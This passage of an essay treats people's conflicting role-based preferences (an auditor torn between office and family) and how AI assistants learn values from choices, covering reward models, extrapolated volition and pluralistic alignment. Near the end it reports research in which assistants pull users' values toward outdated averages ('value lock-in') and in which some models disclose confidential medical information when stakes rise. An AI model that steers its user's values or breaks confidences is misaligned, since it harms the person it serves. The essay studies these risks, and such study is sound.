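In the table, each role's first choice gets 3 points, the second gets 2, the third gets 1 and the last gets 0. When the auditor's points count 1.5 times, R gets 4.5, H gets 5, W gets 4.5 and S gets 1. R wins if the auditor's points count more than twice as much as the sister's, and W wins if they count less than the sister's. The result can depend on a number that Mara would find hard to state. The points are also a guess. Equal gaps between them are right only if she minds each step down the list equally, and as a sister she may think that R is far worse than anything else.

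With her original three roles and options, awarding points by rank produces a three-way tie if the weights are equal. R, H and S each come first once, second once and last once, so each gets 3 points.

### Ranking the roles

Mara can also ask which role should decide a given matter and then follow that role's ranking. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, call this an ownership rule. It assigns each set of available options to one of two rankings, which then "owns" the decision:

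c(A) = the best option in A by the ranking ω(A)

Their rules depend only on the options and the rankings, but ownership could depend on other features of the situation, as it does under Mara's rule that the auditor decides official matters.

The most interesting of their rules gives ownership of the decision to the role whose favourite the other role dislikes less. With the original three options, the auditor's favourite is R, which the sister ranks last, and the sister's favourite is H, which the auditor ranks second. The sister therefore owns the decision, and Mara hands over the file. The same rule picks R when the auditor conflicts with the congregation member, and S when the congregation member conflicts with the sister. Each option wins once, so although the rule seems sensible for two roles, it gives Mara no obvious way to decide when all three conflict.

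An ownership rule also excludes compromises that no role ranks first. With four options, H was second on both lists, and Mara could choose it by a veto or by adding points, but not by giving either role ownership. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call such choices "unowned". In the model with several rankings, they can be explained only as errors or by giving her an extra ranking.

The main difficulty with ranking roles is choosing which role to rank them from. Mara may think as an auditor that auditors should decide, but as a sister that families come first. To choose between these opinions, she would need to rank the ways of ranking roles, which raises the same problem again. She can stop this regress if she accepts some rule in every role, such as stepping aside from a relative's audit. The rule need not be her favourite in any role, as long as she prefers it in every role to having no rule.

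### Evidence for one rule over another

The simplest test is to remove an option that Mara didn't choose. If her choice changes from W to H when R is unavailable, we have evidence for the rule with a limit and against simple priority. The test assumes that the new office policy doesn't change her rankings, but it might if she took it as a sign that the office trusts siblings to stay silent.

Removing R doesn't distinguish a veto from weights, because both give H each time. To distinguish them, we would vary the stakes. If Mara refuses to report her brother for 500 euros in unpaid tax but reports him for 500,000, she is probably weighing the two roles. If she refuses at any amount, she is using a veto, or her weight for family loyalty is so large that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

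Evidence for a ranking of roles would come from cases that share a feature but involve different options. If Mara uses the auditor's standard for every official matter, we should be able to predict what she will do about a cousin's import licence from what she did about a neighbour's tax. Her stated reasons can also help, but we should check them against her later choices.

Predicting what Mara will do is also different from advising her. She might follow her sister's ranking whenever she is tired and think afterwards that she should have stepped aside. A model that predicted this perfectly would still be a poor guide to what she should do. Salant and Rubinstein likewise warn that inferring people's well-being from their choices requires a strong assumption.

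### Enough rankings fit anything

A model with many rankings can look successful because no behaviour could contradict it. With three options, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice, since a person chooses once from each of the three pairs and once from the full set. A single ranking allows only 6 of them. Mara's three role rankings together allow all 24, because every option in every set is best in at least one role. If we pick the active role after seeing what she chose, the model fits any pattern, including one produced by tossing a coin.

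*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) notes that in the model by Kalai and colleagues, the same set of rankings can explain rather different choice patterns. Counting the rankings doesn't fully solve this problem, because nearly all patterns over a large number of options need the maximum number of rankings.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices can also mislead us about simple behaviour. Kalai and colleagues discuss a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He uses one ranking by size and one rule, but explaining his choices takes three rankings when there are eight slices and ten when there are a thousand. The better explanation is that he likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. Kalai and colleagues agree that anyone who knows about such a motive should include it in the description of the options instead.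 They intended their method mainly for cases where we know only the choices.

Voting among roles is just as flexible. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority voting among consistent rankings can produce any pattern of preferences. For instance, to make a majority prefer R to H, we can add the rankings R, H, S and S, R, H, which both place R above H and cancel out on the other two pairs. We can set the result for every other pair in the same way, with two more rankings each. A researcher who is free to invent roles for Mara can therefore find a set that would explain any choices she makes.

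To guard against this, we should decide what her roles are, and which is active, before looking at her choices. We should also test the model on choices that we didn't use to build it. Suppose we have watched Mara handle 60 files. We could use the first 40 to fit two models, one with a single ranking and one with a ranking for each role, and see which better predicts her choices on the other 20. If a separate ranking for "auditor on Thursdays" improves the fit to the first 40 files but not the predictions for the other 20, it has probably captured only noise.

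Even when a model passes this test, we may not be able to tell which values belong together. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi show that under the rule that favours the less disliked option, choices sometimes fit several pairs of rankings equally well. This happens when the options on which a person's two rankings disagree fall into separate groups, and both rankings put every option in one group above every option in the next. We can then swap the two rankings within one group without changing any choice. With m such groups, 2ᵐ⁻¹ pairs of rankings fit, so three groups leave four possibilities. We might learn from Mara's choices that she is torn about her brother's tax, about lending him money and about the congregation's accounts, but not whether the ranking that favours protecting him from the tax office also favours lending him the money.

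## Systems that learn human values

Suppose Mara uses an AI assistant to write her messages. It offers her a candid draft and a tactful one, and she sends whichever she prefers. The developers want the assistant to learn her values from these choices, so that it can eventually write and act for her. Like choice theorists, they have to infer a person's rankings from her behaviour. A choice theorist's mistake would only produce a bad description of Mara, but the developers' mistake will lead the assistant to send the wrong messages to her family.

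### From choices to utilities

Systems of this kind usually assume that people tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, and E[U(c)] is its expected utility. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. With two options, this becomes the logit model:

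P(candid) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is β times the difference in utility between the two drafts. If we know the probability P that Mara picks the candid draft, we can calculate d = ln[P / (1 − P)]. When d is 0, she picks it half the time, and when d is 2.2, she picks it 90 per cent of the time.

Developers train chatbots with much the same formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that scores answers to predict those comparisons. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The comparisons usually come from many people who disagree. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a single reward model averages over their preferences, which biases it towards the majority.

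*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each kind of person a separate reward function. This helps when people disagree with each other, but one person's choices can also conflict between roles, and a single reward function for that person averages over those conflicts.

### Two commitments that look like indifference

Suppose the assistant has recorded 100 of Mara's choices:

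| Setting | Choices | Candid drafts | Share | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 54 | 90% | +2.20 |
| Home | 40 | 4 | 10% | −2.20 |
| Both together | 100 | 58 | 58% | +0.32 |

If the developers pool the choices, they get a gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32, so two firm but opposite preferences look like near indifference, as they did in the model with one ranking and random error. An assistant that always sent the draft she chose more often overall would send the candid one everywhere, matching her choice 90 per cent of the time at work and 10 per cent at home.

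Collecting more choices in the same proportions would only make the developers more confident of the wrong figure. The figure also depends on how Mara spends her week. If she went part-time, so that 40 of the choices came from work and 60 from home, the pooled share would be 42 per cent and the gap −0.32. The assistant would infer that she had come to prefer tact, though her preferences in each role had not changed.

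The formula also can't separate weak preferences from careless choices, because d combines β with the difference in utility. If Mara had strong preferences, a low β could still produce the same 0.32, and she would seem erratic instead of indifferent. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to frustrate her own wishes. Developers therefore have to make some assumptions about Mara that her choices can't confirm, and it is a poor start to assume that she has only one ranking.

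### Letting the reward depend on the role

The obvious fix is to fit Mara's choices at work and at home separately, which is one of the formal alternatives to a single ranking. A reward model can already do this if the prompt makes her role clear. When she asks for a reply to a taxpayer, the model can learn to score candour highly. When she pastes in a paragraph and asks for something shorter, the prompt contains much less evidence of her role.

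*Aligning VLM Assistants with Personalized Situated Cognition* (2025) deals with assistants that interpret images as well as text. It describes a person as a set of roles, each tied to a place, such as "Father@Home" and "Visitor@Museum". To train the reward model, the researchers build pairs of answers by contrasting this set with a false one, in which the same person might be a guide at the museum. A visitor and a guide who photograph the same painting probably want different help. But because the method allows only one role for each place, it treats a father who takes his daughter to the museum only as a visitor.

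*MiCRo* (2025) combines several preference models with a router that uses the context to choose among them. The router was trained on only 50 labelled examples for each attribute and also worked for users it had not encountered. However, the contexts in the test stated what the user wanted from an answer, which Mara's assistant would often have to guess. Adding her past choices to the prompt may not help much, since *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports that reward models make poor use of such examples. That paper instead trains the model further on each user's history, but if Mara's history doesn't record her role, this could teach the model her average preferences across roles.

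Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, suggest that a person's preferences may stay the same while the context changes how much each feature of an option matters. Someone who wants a robot to work safely cares more about its distance from the stove when the stove is hot. In a study with 12 participants, people could teach a system their own preferences of this kind.

Mara's choices fit this description too. Suppose the candid draft offers one unit of candour and the tactful draft one unit of kindness. If she gives candour a weight of 3.2 and kindness a weight of 1 at work, and reverses the weights at home, the candid draft scores 2.2 higher than the tactful one at work and 2.2 lower at home, even though she values both qualities everywhere. We can't tell from her choices whether she has one set of values with changing weights or two separate rankings. The difference would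 matter if she started using the assistant for her choir. If only her weights change, the assistant could reuse the features it had already learned she cares about and learn just their weights for the choir, but if she has separate rankings, it would have to start again.

### What Mara would want on reflection

Developers could instead treat the conflict as something Mara would resolve if she thought about it long enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a version of this for everyone, in which an AI would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, came closer to their own ideals and had grown up together for longer. According to the entry of the same name on LessWrong, a web forum, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

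This has advantages over copying what people choose now. Mara made two remarks about which value always comes first, and she would surely qualify them if she heard them together. An assistant that took either remark literally would serve her badly.

But extrapolation may also erase commitments that people would want to keep. Few people outside Mara's congregation care about settling disputes through its elders, so extrapolating what all of humanity would want might discard that commitment even if every member would stand by it. Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that Mara's own extrapolated values would lose a commitment only if a wiser Mara would give it up. If she would still put impartiality first as an auditor and loyalty first as a sister, the assistant should respect that. This is a good reply, but it means extrapolation might not give the developers one ranking for all her roles.

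The result may also depend on how the person reflects. Julia, the lawyer from a close Latino family, might put her career first after a year of talking about her life with colleagues, but her family first after a year of talking with her cousins. In either case she would know more and have thought longer. To choose between these outcomes, the developers would have to decide whose company makes a person wiser, and they can't get that answer from the extrapolation itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar problem about values that change through drift or deliberate choice, since the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

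### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its own social role rather than to satisfy preferences. They also argue that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

In their view, developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When people compare two chatbot answers for helpfulness, they mostly judge how well each answer does its job. Someone who dislikes poetry can still say which of two sonnets better follows the instructions. A reward model trained on such judgments may be a reasonable guide to writing sonnets, but it doesn't describe what is good for the user overall. There is also little reason to expect it to work in very different settings.

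The relevant role here is the assistant's, and Mara's roles matter as facts about the person it serves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would be cautious about assuming that her preferences in one setting hold in another. For example, it would ask before assuming that she wants to be as candid in a christening speech as she is at the office. It would recognise that some choices are hard, and help her make them without pretending to know the answer. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help her harm other people.

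The main danger is that a role's standards can be unjust. A scheduling system that met the standards of J's railway would have kept the trains to the camps on time. If everyone in Mara's office took wine from firms, an assistant that followed the office's customs would help the staff plan more lenient audits of those firms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that such customs lack the agreement of the people they affect, including taxpayers. They also warn against settling standards by majority, because most of the people who label training data may overlook some forms of discrimination. They would sometimes give more weight to the people a harm affects most directly, or let those people veto a use of the system.

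This is a much better test than local custom, but somebody still has to decide who counts as affected and make sure they are heard, and J's society would not have consulted the passengers.

### Many communities and many authorities

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) approach the design of AI systems through their theory of how people judge what is appropriate. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They compare this to dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which leads to a different but consistent geometry. They think Yudkowsky's proposal treats lasting disagreement as a mistake, and that imposing any single vision of human values risks coercion.

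They recommend four principles:

- Contextual grounding: systems should have detailed information about their setting, including people's social roles.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share the decisions.

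A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that handles technical support. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single system used in every setting has to be bland enough to be acceptable in the strictest one.

This approach suits Mara's ordinary weeks, because her office and her congregation could each have an assistant that follows its own norms. But someone has to decide which context applies. If Mara writes to her brother from her desk about his accounts, the message could count as either work or family. If users decided, her colleague could classify his dealings with generous firms as private friendships, but if the office decided, it would have a say in Mara's family life. The assistant would also need to know who her brother is and what he does for a living. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of privacy and recommend safeguards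 such as processing data on the user's own device.

Community standards can also be unjust, and Leibo and colleagues deny that every standard is acceptable. They note that societies defend some widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, and they would let the developer of an underlying model keep basic safety limits in every version. But they justify such norms as practical ways of living together, and an injustice doesn't always threaten the peace. For example, a congregation that pressed its members never to report fraud could remain peaceful for decades.

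Leibo and colleagues look to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to manage conflicts between communities. Such institutions can also help when the conflict is within one person, as Mara's is. Her office's rule about declaring relatives is an example, and her assistant could remind her of it in her first week.

### Whether models adapt a value to its setting

An assistant that follows a role's standards has to recognise when a change of setting changes what a value requires. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tests this for honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, using 24 professional and regulatory documents to establish what each value requires in each field. For example, a doctor may withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, but a lawyer may not knowingly mislead a court to help a client.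 A model passes if its advice changes when, and only when, the professional rule changes. We applied the same test to Mara when we accepted "as an auditor", but not "as an auditor on Thursdays", as a reason for a different standard.

In the main experiment, 12 language models answered 107 scenarios ten times each. On average, the actions they recommended scored 95.9 per cent for agreement with the professional rules, but only 46.1 per cent of the answers cited the right professional framework. That rate ranged from 25.6 to 76.9 per cent across models. Most of the other answers relied on general principles or ordinary moral intuition. A model can often reach the right action that way, so the high score for actions is weak evidence that the models had learned how the rules differ between professions.

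A second experiment used 144 scenarios to vary details that should not have changed the answer. Naming the profession changed scores by only about one percentage point, as did making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker. The stakes had a much larger effect, with scores of 93.7 per cent when they were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low.

Some models did far worse than these averages suggest. On honesty towards patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 per cent when the stakes were high but 8.8 per cent when they were low. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes, even though neither version was serious enough to justify breaking a confidence. Both models became more willing to disclose information as the stakes rose. An assistant that behaves this way might keep quiet about a small error in a patient's treatment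 but reveal a secret that it should have kept.

No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios, and the three judges were language models that were also among the 12 under test. But the judges weren't shown which model had written each answer, and the gap between high and low stakes was 9.2 to 11.3 points whichever judge the researchers used. A more important limit for this report is that each scenario isolates one value in one profession, so the results don't show what a model would advise a doctor whose patient is her brother.

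### Assistants that change what they measure

An assistant that learns Mara's values may also influence them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 pairs of users and personal assistants, typically over 10,000 steps. They represented each user's values by 60 numbers, 40 for values that concern the whole society and 20 for those of a local group. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, the model is:

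change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. The parameter α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how fast the user adapts to her surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by this distance:

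lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The researchers' default settings include λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. With no influence from the assistant, the user is 20 steps behind. An influence of 0.1 doubles this to 40, and 0.5 raises it to 120. The assistant's picture of the user is an average of her past, so it keeps pulling her back towards values she is leaving behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk "value lock-in". Users may not notice it, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

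These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues built a pull towards the past into the model and treated every change in conditions as one that users should follow. They acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights. The simulation also doesn't measure how strongly real assistants influence people, because the researchers chose the value of α themselves.

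They also prove that groups can converge on an average when people influence one another much more than they learn from their own surroundings. Social influence causes this convergence, not the assistants. But in an extension of the model, a fixed set of values chosen by the developer also draws the groups together.

Each simulated user has only one set of values, but we can adapt the equations to Mara. Suppose the best value for candour is +1 at work and −1 at home, she spends equal time in each, and the assistant keeps a single average picture of her, so that M = 0. Her values in each role settle where the two pulls balance:

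α(0 − V) + w(E − V) = 0, so V = wE / (α + w)

With the default settings of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, V is +⅓ at work and −⅓ at home, so each of Mara's commitments shrinks to a third of its strength. In the original model, the pull disappears once conditions stop changing, because the assistant's estimate comes to match the user's values. Here it never disappears, because the average of two opposite values matches neither. The assistant would start by wrongly estimating that Mara is nearly indifferent, and its influence would make that estimate more accurate by weakening her commitments.

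Keeping a separate picture of the user for each role would remove this problem, provided the assistant knew which role she was in. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose reducing the assistant's influence when the user's values no longer fit her surroundings, and updating its picture of her faster. That might help someone who has just moved to a new country, but in J's society it would have helped people adapt to the wrong norms.

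### A message that belongs to two roles

Suppose Mara's colleague emails her to ask what she knows about her brother's cash sales, and the assistant has to draft a reply. The pooled model slightly favours candour, but only because she makes more of her choices at work. With separate rankings, the assistant has strong evidence for both a candid reply and a discreet one. If it decides by place, it will treat the message as work because it arrived at the office, and may disclose what her brother said at the christening.

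None of the three proposals settles what Mara should say. A prediction of what a wiser Mara would want is useful only if she would reach a definite answer, and she might not. The office's rule about relatives determines who audits her brother, but it doesn't cover what she tells the auditor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant would explain the conflict and leave the choice to her, though it might refuse to write that her brother's books are in order if she knew they weren't.

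Leaving the choice to Mara is probably the best of these responses, partly because it lets her give an answer she has never given. She could say that she would rather not answer questions about her brother. The assistant couldn't learn this from her 100 choices, since each was between a candid draft and a tactful one.

But an assistant can ask Mara only when she is available. If it will be answering her email while she is on holiday, she has to tell it beforehand to hold any message from the office that concerns her family. She can do that only if she foresees that a message might involve both her work and family roles.
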